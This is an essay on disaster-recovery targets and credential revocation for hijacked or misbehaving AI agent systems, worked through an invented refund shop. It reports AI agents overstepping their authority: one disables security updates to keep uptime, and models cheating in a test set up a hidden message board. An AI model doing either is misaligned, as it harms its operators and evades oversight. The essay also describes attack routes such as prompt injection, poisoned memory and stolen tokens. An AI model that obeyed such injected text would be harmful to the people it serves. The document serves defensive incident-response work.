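# Graceful degradation and recovery targets for AI agent systems after a security failure

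## Recovery targets, and what AI agents change

Disaster recovery is the work of restoring a computer service after a failure. Planners decide in advance how long a business can go without the service and how much recent data it can tolerate losing, then buy backups, spare machines and staff time to meet those targets. Most plans deal with physical problems such as fire, power cuts and broken equipment.

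An AI agent system can break down in those ways too, but it can also fail while every machine works. An attacker may take it over, or it may do something nobody authorised, and it keeps running at full speed with valid keys. The operator then has to cut off its access, keep essential work going by other means, restore data that the incident did not touch, and decide when to rely on the system again. The usual recovery targets help with this, but some of their assumptions fit a server room fire better than a hijacked agent.

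### The parts of an agent system, and an invented shop

An AI agent system is one or more large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, together with the software, memory and credentials they use. A tool call is a single action on another system, such as reading a customer's record or issuing a refund. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a key, token, certificate or cloud session. In larger systems, an orchestrator agent divides up a task and starts sub-agents, giving each part of its own authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes much the same parts and warns that operators cannot always see when an agent starts sub-agents or how far a chain of delegation runs.

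*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes an agent's memory as stored state that includes task lists, permissions, credentials and outstanding commitments as well as old conversations. Any of these can influence or authorize what the agent does next.

Here is an invented example, with invented figures. An online shop runs one orchestrator and 20 sub-agents that answer customers, look up orders and pay refunds. Together they make 10 tool calls a second, about one call every two seconds for each agent. One call in 50 is a refund, and the average refund is $40, so refunds leave the shop at

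10 × 1/50 × $40 = $8 a second,

or $28,800 an hour. (It is a big shop. That comes to roughly $690,000 in refunds a day.) Each agent proves its rights with an access token, a credential that is valid for a fixed period and that other systems often accept without asking the issuer again. The shop's tokens last 60 minutes. Backups of its records and of the agents' memory run every 6 hours. The owner will tolerate $5,000 of wrongful refunds, 4 hours without full service and 6 hours of lost records.

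If something goes wrong in this shop and the agents keep their usual pace and mix of calls, but every refund they pay is wrongful, the shop loses $8 a second. This is a middle case, chosen for convenience. An attacker who turned every call into a $40 refund would take $400 a second, and one trying to avoid notice would take much less than $8 a second.

### How the operator loses control

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the shop, a customer's complaint might include a paragraph telling the agent to send refunds to a different card. The text can also come from a web page or document the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent carries out the instructions with its own.

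An attacker with stolen credentials can bypass the agent entirely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute the danger to keys that are unchanging, shared between agents or poorly protected. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a current case in which attackers used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework, to search the code-hosting site GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in to an organisation's systems. The attackers' agents then used the applications to act inside those organisations. Switching off the shop's models would not stop this kind of attack, because a stolen token works from any computer until the systems it gives access to stop accepting it.

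Poisoned memory works more slowly, because an attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's stored state during one ordinary interaction and it takes effect long after the attacker's session has ended. For example, the attacker could add a note to the shop's customer files saying that a certain buyer "has standing approval for refunds." Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt does not repair this, since the harmful content is already in the stored data.

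Agents can also exceed their authority with no attacker involved. The six agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. Such behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes that most of the incidents occurred in real use.

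The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may treat this last case separately. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance for each. The split probably matters little in the first hour of an incident, because the operator has to cut the agent's access either way, but it matters afterwards. If no attacker got in, there is no entry point to close, and an operator who restores the same model with the same instructions may well restore the cause of the incident along with them.

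### Downtime, data loss and the limit that is missing

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Special Publication 800-34; Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) provides the standard American definitions of the recovery targets.

Maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest total outage of a business process that its owner will accept, counting every kind of impact. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest planned time from the loss of a system resource to its restoration, set so that the outage does not unacceptably affect other resources, the processes it supports or the MTD. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before the disruption to which the operator can recover the data, given the most recent backup. Practitioners usually state the RPO as a duration, which is the longest period before the failure whose data the owner accepts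 losing.

An MTD applies to a business process, while an RTO applies to a system component that supports it. In an example with made-up times, NIST gives invoice processing an MTD of 72 hours and answering inquiries an MTD of 36 hours, and it sets RTOs for components such as the web server and the database server. The RTO normally has to be shorter than the MTD, because someone still has to work through the backlog once the system is back. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* calls the time this takes the work recovery time, and defines the MTD as the RTO plus the work recovery time. The RPO is not part of this sum because it limits data loss rather than downtime. A service can return within ten minutes and still be missing a day's orders.

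For the shop, the 4 hours is an MTD. If staff need an hour to clear the queue of waiting customers, the agents' RTO can be at most 3 hours. The 6 hours of records is an RPO.

The $5,000 fits none of the definitions. They limit waiting and lost data, but not the harm a system does while it is up. This is by design, since NIST states that contingency planning addresses availability, which is one of three security objectives alongside confidentiality and integrity. A hijacked refund agent with perfect uptime has no availability problem. An owner who sets only an RTO and an RPO for such a system has therefore left out a limit on harm, which an attacker will test first.

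These are all targets, and setting a target doesn't show that anyone can meet it. The measured result is called recovery time actual, which Cutover, a recovery software vendor, defines as the time a recovery really took, in a test or a live event. Splunk's *Recovery Point Objective (RPO) vs. Recovery Time Objective (RTO)* makes the same distinction. According to TechTarget, most organisations treat the RPO as the interval between backups, which confuses the limit on data loss with the backup schedule meant to keep within it. The shop's backup interval and RPO are both 6 hours, so if one backup is unusable, the loss can approach 12 hours.

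### Containment, eradication and recovery

Security teams use different terms from disaster planners, and speak of incidents rather than outages. NIST's current incident response guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind or used to get in, such as malware, breached accounts and vulnerabilities. Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work normally.

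In the shop, containment means no more money goes to the attacker. Eradication means deleting the poisoned note and closing the route it took into the files. Recovery means the agents serve customers again, using data that somebody has checked.

NIST lists disabling breached accounts under eradication, but for agents it makes more sense to count withdrawing credentials as containment, since that is usually what stops the harm. Containment also differs from a shutdown. An attacker may still be able to use a stolen token after the operator has stopped every model. An operator can also withdraw only the agents' permission to pay refunds and let them keep answering questions about delivery dates. This is a degraded mode, a state defined in advance in which the system keeps some functions and loses others.

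When NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The shop's 4-hour target therefore looks optimistic, unless the owner can restore full service well before the investigation ends.

### One timeline

Eight points are enough to place most of what an operator does after a security failure.

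| Point | What happens | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise | An attacker gains control, or an agent first acts beyond its authority | An agent reads a message with hidden instructions and obeys them |
| Detection | A person or a monitoring tool picks up a sign of trouble | An alarm goes off over refunds to unfamiliar cards |
| Decision | Somebody with the authority to act, or a rule set in advance, settles on a response | The duty manager decides to cut the agents off |
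| Revocation order | The operator orders the withdrawal of the credentials | The token issuer receives the order |
| Last acceptance of the old credential | A system honours the old credential for the last time | The payment service accepts one final request |
| Degraded service | The system runs with reduced functions | Agents answer questions and staff pay the refunds |
| Restored service | All functions are back | Agents pay refunds again, under extra checks |
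| Trusted service | The operator has enough evidence to return to normal authority | The extra checks end |

This order is typical but can vary. An operator may well switch to degraded service at the moment of decision, while old tokens still work in some places.

Several measures are intervals between these points. Dwell time runs from compromise to detection. Revocation time runs from the order until no system accepts the old credential. An RTO limits the downtime between the loss of full service and its restoration. In a security failure, that loss often begins with the response rather than the attack. In November 2026, an attack on Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, exposed users' password hashes and live tokens. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that this exposure prompted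 the shutdown of key services.

Damage accumulates from the moment of compromise, but downtime begins only when the operator shuts the system down. An operator who waits to be sure of a compromise therefore delays the outage but allows more damage. Nelson and colleagues accept that a team may sometimes delay containment to watch an intruder and gather evidence, but they warn that the intruder could use the time to reach other systems.

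Detection and decision get separate rows because an alert doesn't stop a failure by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and in July the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under a plan that required detection within minutes, that alert would have counted as a success.

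### Four assumptions that agents strain

Operators can already write an RTO and an RPO for an agent system, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers to do so. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent platforms, argues for specifying recovery at deployment and for judging platforms on containment, revocation and acceptable recovery time as well as on the attacks they block. But when Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory, they found only 27 with any mechanism for rolling back to an earlier state, and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or what it cost. The 435 works are a sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Researchers also have not agreed on what a "recovered" agent is.

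One problem is that the classical targets assume that failure is visible at once. Users complain within minutes when a server dies, but a hijacked agent keeps producing ordinary-looking work under a trusted identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the resulting logs appear legitimate, which delays detection. The shop pays 17,280 refunds on a normal day, and a wrongful one looks like the rest. Even an AI developer can miss the signs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, a group of models had set up a hidden message board to swap ways of cheating.

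The RPO also depends on the newest backup being good. NIST's definition refers to the most recent copy, which is the right one to restore after a disk failure. After a compromise that went unnoticed for a day, the shop's last four backups may all contain the poisoned note, and the operator would then need an older one. The agent may also have had access to the backups. In the experiments in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), when an attack destroyed both the agent's files and its backups, only copies in storage outside the agent's authority survived.

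Restarting an agent does not bring back the system as it was, for two reasons. The same prompt can lead to different actions, because language models have an element of chance and the surrounding data has changed. Restarting also doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, studied the rollback functions of existing agent frameworks and got one of them to pay twice. In the shop, this could happen if the operator restores an agent to just before it paid an approved refund. The approval is still there but the agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again, even if the restored state is entirely correct.

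Finally, the targets are set in hours because damage used to grow slowly enough for people to follow. NIST advises choosing an RTO by weighing the rising cost of a longer disruption against the expense of a faster recovery, and the RTOs in its illustration run from 12 to 36 hours. A dishonest clerk who issued one fraudulent $40 refund every five minutes would need more than ten hours to cost the shop $5,000, and a colleague might notice within a few hours. The agents pay a refund every five seconds, so they reach $5,000 in a little over ten minutes, when a token issued at the start is still valid for most of an hour.

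## How an agent's keys and permissions are revoked

The shop's operator can revoke an agent's token at any time, but this normally changes only a record at the issuer, the service that gave out the token. The payment service and the order database check requests separately, so the old token keeps working at each one until that system applies the change. The delay depends on the type of credential and how the receiving system checks it.

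### What an agent may hold

An API key is a fixed string that identifies an application, and it usually works until somebody deletes it. Even then, the deletion takes time to reach all of the issuer's servers. Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a new Google key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The success rate fell erratically, and one minute after deletion it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. Google told users in its console that a deleted key no longer worked, and it closed Leon's report as "won't fix". But Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute, so the long delay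 is probably not an unavoidable result of Google's size.

Access tokens usually come with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an application exchanges for new access tokens. Many systems that receive an access token check only its signature and expiry time, so revoking the refresh token prevents renewal but leaves the current access token working. In Microsoft's sign-in service, that token can keep working for 90 minutes, even if an administrator has also disabled the account, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). In the shop, an access token can keep working for 60 minutes after the refresh token is revoked.

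A cloud role session gives temporary access to whatever a named role is allowed to do. On AWS, a session can last up to 12 hours. Nobody can revoke a session's credentials once AWS has issued them. However, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request, so the operator can make them useless by changing the role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a policy to the role, denying everything to sessions that began before someone presses it or up to about 30 seconds after. The 30 seconds allow for the time the policy takes to spread.

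The policy doesn't cover sessions that begin later, so an attacker who can still open sessions can open another. It also blocks everyone else who was using the role, which is a good reason not to let agents share a role with staff. If a resource, such as a storage bucket, has its own policy that grants the agent access, the operator has to add a denial there too.

On Google Cloud, how quickly a revocation takes effect depends on where the operator makes the change. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that an edit to an access policy typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer. Removing an account from a group typically takes several minutes and can take hours, and removals generally take longer than additions. In an emergency, an operator should deny the agent access directly in the policy and update its group memberships afterwards.

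Certificates tie a cryptographic key to an identity. Operators often give software short-lived certificates and revoke access by not renewing them, so the current certificate stays valid until it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives one hour as the typical lifetime of a certificate under SPIFFE, a common identity system for software.

Sub-agents make revocation harder. If the shop's orchestrator has obtained a separate token for each sub-agent, cancelling the orchestrator's token may leave 20 others working. Deochake uses the term "zombie agent" for a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent is revoked. Microsoft's identity service partly addresses this problem by letting administrators create agents from a shared template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft's *Agent identities*, an administrator can disable every agent made from one blueprint,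 or withdraw a permission from all of them. A disabled agent cannot receive tokens or sign in. However, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach every agent under it.

### The main methods and their delays

There are six main ways to make a receiving system refuse an old credential.

| Method | What the receiving system relies on | Delay after the order | If the network fails |
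| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | The end time in the credential | Up to the remaining lifetime (60 minutes in the shop) | Old credentials still expire, but legitimate agents cannot renew theirs |
| Introspection | The issuer's answer at each use | Usually under a second, plus the life of any stored answer | The system refuses everyone or accepts tokens unchecked, depending on its settings |
| Status list | A downloaded list of revoked credentials | The age of the copy, from seconds to an hour | The system keeps using an old copy, unless its settings forbid that |
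| Pushed events | Notices from the issuer | Seconds to about 15 minutes | The notice does not arrive, and the token can run to its expiry |
| Denial at a gateway | Rules at a checkpoint that every call passes | About 5 seconds in one test | The gateway in that test refused all calls once its stored data expired |
| Heartbeats | A recent signed signal from the parent agent | Up to 40 seconds at the default settings | Agents that receive no signals lose access within about the same time |

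Letting tokens expire requires no action, but it takes longer than the average remaining lifetime suggests. If the 20 sub-agents' one-hour tokens were issued at random times within the past hour, the average token has 30 minutes left, but the last one to expire has about 57 minutes left on average. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, proposes tokens that last 5 minutes and cover a single task, with a way to revoke one token, one agent, one task or a whole chain of delegation in under 30 seconds. The 30 seconds is a design figure, and Artis gives no measurements. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting a credential by number of operations instead of time. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its human users and found that they made the service less reliable without removing the risk. Signing in again doesn't inconvenience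 an agent, but the reliability problem remains because, with 5-minute tokens, an outage at the issuer stops every agent within 5 minutes.

With introspection, the receiving system sends each token to the issuer to check whether it is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that this adds a network step, and so a delay, to each transaction. At the shop's 10 calls a second, the load would be trivial. It is harder to decide what the system should do when the issuer does not respond. Deochake writes that introspection "fails open", meaning the system lets requests through, but the owner of a payment service can normally set the system to refuse them, in which case refunds stop whenever the issuer is down.

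A status list lets receiving systems check for revoked credentials without contacting the issuer each time. The issuer publishes a compact file that marks revoked credentials. Receiving systems download this file from time to time, so a revoked credential still works at each system until its next download.

The issuer can push a notice to every subscribing system as soon as something changes, so those systems don't have to query it constantly or wait for a download. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards for sharing security notices in September 2025, including the Shared Signals Framework, which covers delivery, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages such as "session revoked". Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe delivery by push or by polling, with acknowledgement. In an emergency, acknowledgements let the operator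 see which systems have not confirmed the notice.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a large deployment that follows CAEP. After an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft's sign-in service notifies programs such as Exchange, which then refuse the user's current token and send the user back to sign in. Microsoft aims for near-instant response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day to take effect. Because Microsoft relies on these notices, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, so a lost notice could leave a revoked user with access for much longer than it would with one-hour tokens.

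The version for software identities covers much less. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data. Developers have to opt in, and it excludes managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud manages for applications. It doesn't protect an agent that pays refunds through another company's service.

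A gateway is a checkpoint between the agents and their tools, where the operator can block a whole class of calls with one rule. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long such a gateway took to start refusing requests after a revocation. The gateway checked for updates every 5 seconds, and the delay averaged 2.6 seconds and never exceeded 5.2. This is fast enough for the shop if the payment service refuses any request that doesn't come through the gateway. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen token can bypass the gateway.

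### Heartbeat-bound credentials

With heartbeats, silence revokes access. A parent agent must keep sending signed signals, and its sub-agents can act only while they hold a recent one. Deochake's scheme works in four steps:

1. **Setup.** The parent derives a key for each sub-agent from its own keys, and it keeps a separate pair of keys for heartbeats. The sub-agent's credential contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the parent's public heartbeat key and the sub-agent's name, which ties it to that parent.
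2. **Heartbeat.** Time runs in numbered intervals, 10 seconds long by default. In each interval the parent hashes its public heartbeat key together with the interval's number, and signs the result.
3. **Request.** The receiving system sends the sub-agent a random number as a challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the interval number and the heartbeat's signature.
4. **Check.** The receiving system compares the heartbeat's interval number with the current one, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. It then checks the heartbeat's signature, the tie to the parent and the sub-agent's own signature.

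The check requires only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it works without a network. To revoke, the operator stops the parent. Deochake proves a limit on how long the sub-agents can continue:

delay ≤ maximum heartbeat age + interval + clock error

At the default settings, an agent that holds the latest heartbeat keeps its access for 30 to 40 seconds after the operator stops its parent, plus any clock error. The delay varies because the system counts in whole 10-second intervals. If the parent issues heartbeat 100 at the start of interval 100, the system accepts it until the end of interval 103. The agent therefore keeps its access for 40 seconds if the operator stops the parent immediately after that heartbeat, and for 30 seconds if the operator stops it at the end of interval 100. Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds at the default settings, and 7.8 seconds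 with two-second intervals, for which the limit is 8. With a receiving clock 30 seconds slow, the delay reached 70 seconds. A fast clock cuts off legitimate agents early.

Deochake also tried the scheme on five working agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a sandbox. After Deochake killed their orchestrator, the agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds of observation. The agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second. At that pace, the agents with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

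In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the agent still made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but all 10 attempts failed.

Deochake's main result, a 90-fold improvement, compares heartbeats, at 40 seconds, with a one-hour token that nobody can revoke early. Heartbeats are slower than a gateway that takes 5 seconds. Their main advantage is that the check still works when a receiving system has lost contact with the issuer. All of these tests are Deochake's own and ran on a single workstation or in a sandbox, so they provide little evidence about behaviour across a large network.

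The scheme can also cut off agents that have done nothing wrong. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents, the system wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats went missing, and 1.24% when 30% did. An agent in steady operation is cut off only after it misses four heartbeats in a row, which should happen 0.01% of the time at 10% loss. Most of the 0.15% probably comes from the start of the run, when an agent that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. The simulation also assumes that losses are independent, which they are not in a real outage. If the orchestrator's connection fails for 40 seconds, every sub-agent stops.

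Deochake suggests either sending heartbeats by two routes or letting the parent issue three intervals' worth in advance. Either change cuts the 0.15% to 0.01%. Issuing in advance can delay revocation, although Deochake presents both methods as safe. A sub-agent that already holds the next three heartbeats can keep working for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, unless the operator can also reach the receiving systems to replace the parent's key.

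Stealing the parent's heartbeat key is worse, because the thief can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every receiving system to drop that key, which requires the network. Deochake acknowledges this and recommends keeping the key in protected hardware.

The design has two other weaknesses. First, Deochake suggests giving tokens a formal lifetime of about 24 hours, since access is meant to end when the heartbeats stop. Any receiving system that skips the heartbeat check would then accept a stolen token for up to a day, much longer than the shop's hour. Second, the scheme revokes a single sub-agent by not sending it heartbeats, but all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so a hijacked one could get it from a sibling. One of the proposed delivery methods already has agents pass heartbeats to each other.

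### Revoking a whole tree of agents

Deochake's largest live test had 49 agents on four levels: 1 root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 agents lost access within the 20-second limit.

The published algorithm does not explain this result, because it checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. When the root stops, the coordinators lose their own access, but the algorithm does not stop them from issuing heartbeats. Their workers would keep presenting fresh heartbeats, so a hijacked coordinator could keep its whole branch working indefinitely.

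The software in the test probably went beyond the algorithm by requiring a heartbeat from every ancestor. Deochake writes that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the tree, which suggests such a requirement. The timings also fit, because the last refusals came after 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds on the three levels below the root, whereas the delays should have added up if each level had waited for the one above it to stop sending heartbeats. But the timings would look the same if the test had stopped every heartbeat at once. In a smaller test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, and a small timing error could explain the extra 0.16 seconds.

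*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats the cascade as established under Deochake's assumptions about timing and keys, which seems premature for anyone building from the published algorithm. An operator who wants the cascade should have receiving systems require a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor. Based on Deochake's timings, each extra level would add about 0.08 milliseconds. With ordinary tokens, the equivalent is to look up each parent token in turn, which takes longer the deeper the tree is, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* points out.

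Real agent systems are often not trees at all. Suppose that both the shop's orchestrator and a separate warehouse system may give work to the same stock-checking agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority when an operator withdraws one delegation. If G is the network of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, the agents to cut off are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

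that is, the agents that a trusted starting point could reach before the withdrawal but not after it. The stock checker keeps its authority, because the warehouse still vouches for it.

Simpler rules stop either too many agents or too few. Cutting off every agent below the withdrawn link stops shared agents that have another valid source of authority, and Liu and colleagues counted 320 such cases in 500 recorded workflow runs. Cutting off only the agents in the operator's own organisation misses any that another organisation runs. Handling withdrawals one at a time can also miss agents. If an operator withdraws both of the stock checker's links and the software assesses each separately, the other link still counts as valid each time, so the agent keeps its authority.

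The exact rule is right for routine changes but a risky default during an attack. A shared agent that took instructions from a hijacked orchestrator may carry poisoned data, even if others vouch for it. It is probably safer to cut off everything below the orchestrator, then readmit each shared agent once someone has checked it.

### What keeps going after revocation

Even when every system refuses the old credential, harm can continue by other routes.

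Revoking an agent's own token does not disable other keys that the agent may have read from a configuration file and passed on. An attacker can also use an old key to make a new one. Leon describes earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

Queued work can also survive revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But a queue had already accepted a job from that task, and a worker elsewhere can still run it because nothing checks the token again. For a shop's agent, the job could be a batch of refunds scheduled for midnight.

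Zhu and Wang tested the problem with simulated actions on a local system. When they only cancelled the task, the system accepted a late action in both runs. When they also withdrew the authority at its source, the system still accepted one. It refused the late action only when they added a fence, a check that the receiving system makes at the moment of the action to reject anything that relies on the old authority. The test involved no outside services, so it shows the logic but not how any real provider behaves.

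Commands left in a queue can also run after access is restored. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), the researchers replaced the tokens for six simulated Android devices on the server, then sent the devices commands. The commands stayed in the queue, and all six devices carried them out once the researchers restored their access. After an attack, restoring access this way would run any commands the attacker had left in the queue.

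Calls already in progress may also finish. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks, and none reliably stopped everything. Some tool calls took effect after the framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. In all five frameworks that can pause for approval, one action waited while another from the same step went ahead. When Khan ran live models on tasks designed to expose this fault, it appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear in more natural customer service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time, but a prompt injection could trigger it.

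The underlying protocols guarantee little more. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in their current versions. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one, with no guarantee that any of them stops. Khan's remedy is again a check outside the framework that every action must pass. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per change.

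Finally, other organisations may not know about the revocation. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, cites the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat agent and argues that connected companies have no standard way to receive a revocation signal. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity products. The claim is too strong, because the OpenID Foundation's standards for such signals were already final by then. In July 2026 the foundation published the *CAEP Interoperability Profile*, which sets out the minimum that products must support to exchange these signals. But *OpenID CAEP 1.0* describes events that pass between "cooperating" senders and receivers, so the operator needs a phone number for any partner that has not signed up.

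### A sound order

The order of the steps matters because some of them undo others. An operator who ends an agent's sessions before blocking new ones may find it signed in again a minute later. For the shop, a sensible order is:

1. Block refunds at the payment service or gateway. This works whichever credential the attacker has, and it can also catch queued jobs and late calls.
2. Stop new access. Disable the agents' identities, revoke their refresh tokens and remove their right to open role sessions. If the agents use heartbeats, stop the orchestrator now.
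3. End current sessions and delete keys, starting with the orchestrator's and then covering everything it passed on.
4. Stop the remaining agents and freeze their queues. Keep a copy for the investigation.
5. Replace every secret the agents could read, and delete any credential that appeared after the compromise.
6. Tell partner organisations, and ask each one to confirm that it refuses the old credentials.
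7. Clear the frozen queues before giving any agent new credentials.

If two people are available, one can stop the agents while the other blocks refunds. Stopping the agents is not enough, since a stolen token would still work. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assumes that the operator has a deny-everything policy in place before the emergency, and recommends automating nearly all the steps. This is good advice for agents too, because writing the policy during an attack will probably take longer than the ten minutes in which the shop can lose $5,000.

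### A revocation drill

The documentation gives typical delays before a revocation takes effect, but the shop needs to measure its own. It can adapt Leon's method by revoking a test credential and then trying it repeatedly until it stops working.

The team creates test credentials of every kind the agents hold, including one that the orchestrator passes to a sub-agent. It lists every system that accepts them and picks a harmless call for each, such as reading a dummy record or refunding a test card. Just before the order to revoke the credentials, the team queues a job and starts a slow call. It then revokes the credentials, following the emergency procedure, and tries them on every system several times a second. The result for each system is the time from the order to the last time it accepts a credential.

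A short period without a successful request is weak evidence that a key has been revoked everywhere. If 1% of a provider's servers still accept the key and the team sends four requests a second to random servers, there is about a 9% chance that none will succeed in a full minute. Five minutes without a success would be very unlikely. The team should also test from several places. In one trial, Leon sent requests from three regions at once, and in the first minute 82% succeeded from the eastern United States, 60% from Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia.

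One drill is not enough to show how long a revoked key can keep working. Even after ten trials, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than all of them, if the trials are alike. Leon advises assuming that a deleted Google key keeps working for 30 minutes, about 7 minutes longer than the longest trial.

Some runs should include a fault, such as a receiving system that cannot reach the issuer or a clock that is 30 seconds slow. The team should also repeat the drill after restoring a backup, since old data can bring back access that the operator had revoked. If the team cannot test a partner's system, it should record the result as unknown. Zhu and Wang apply the same rule and never count a timeout as proof that access has ended.

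Suppose the shop's payment service stops accepting the test token after 5 seconds, but the order database accepts it for 58 minutes because it checks only the signature and expiry time. The shop's revocation time is then 58 minutes. The refunds stop almost at once, but an attacker could still read customers' orders during that time.

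## How fast revocation must be

Whether the shop can accept the delays it measured in the drill depends on how much harm the agents can do each second and how much time has passed when the operator gives the order, and in some cases no revocation is fast enough.

### Working out the time available

Suppose that a hijacked agent system acts at a steady pace. The total harm is then roughly

loss = h × r × (D + C + R) + h × q,

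where h is the average harm per action, r is the number of actions per second, D is the time to detect the compromise, C is the time to decide on a response, R is the revocation time, and q is the number of calls already in progress that still take effect afterwards. If L is the largest loss the owner will tolerate, the longest acceptable revocation time is

R = L / (h × r) − q / r − D − C.

If the answer is zero or negative, the tolerable loss is used up by the time anyone orders revocation, and no speed is fast enough.

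The shop loses $8 a second, or $0.80 a call, so its losses reach $5,000 after 625 seconds. If monitoring takes 8 minutes to raise an alarm and the duty manager takes 2 minutes to act on it, the shop has 25 seconds left to revoke the agents' access.

Calls in progress reduce the 25 seconds a little. Khan treats an action as executed at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer take it back, so a check just before that point can still stop a late call. If each of the 20 agents has one call past that check, the expected cost is $16, equivalent to 2 seconds. Queued refunds matter more because each one costs $40 instead of $0.80, so five would use up all 25 seconds.

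With the same 10 minutes for detection and decision, and leaving out calls in progress, the delays reported for different kinds of revocation lead to these losses:

| How access ends | Revocation time | Total loss in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial at a gateway | 5 seconds | $4,840 |
| Heartbeats at the default settings | 40 seconds | $5,120 |
| Pushed notice, at Microsoft's stated maximum | 15 minutes | $12,000 |
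| Deletion of a Google API key, median | 16 minutes | $12,480 |
| Expiry of a new one-hour token | 60 minutes | $33,600 |

Every row includes $4,800 that the shop loses before the order. A shop that already has a gateway can save at most $40 by revoking faster, while detecting the attack one minute sooner would save $480.

Revocation speed also matters less when the attacker steals slowly. A thief who takes one $40 refund every 500 seconds needs more than 17 hours to reach $5,000. Waiting an hour for a token to expire adds only $288 to the loss, so the shop should put its effort into noticing the theft.

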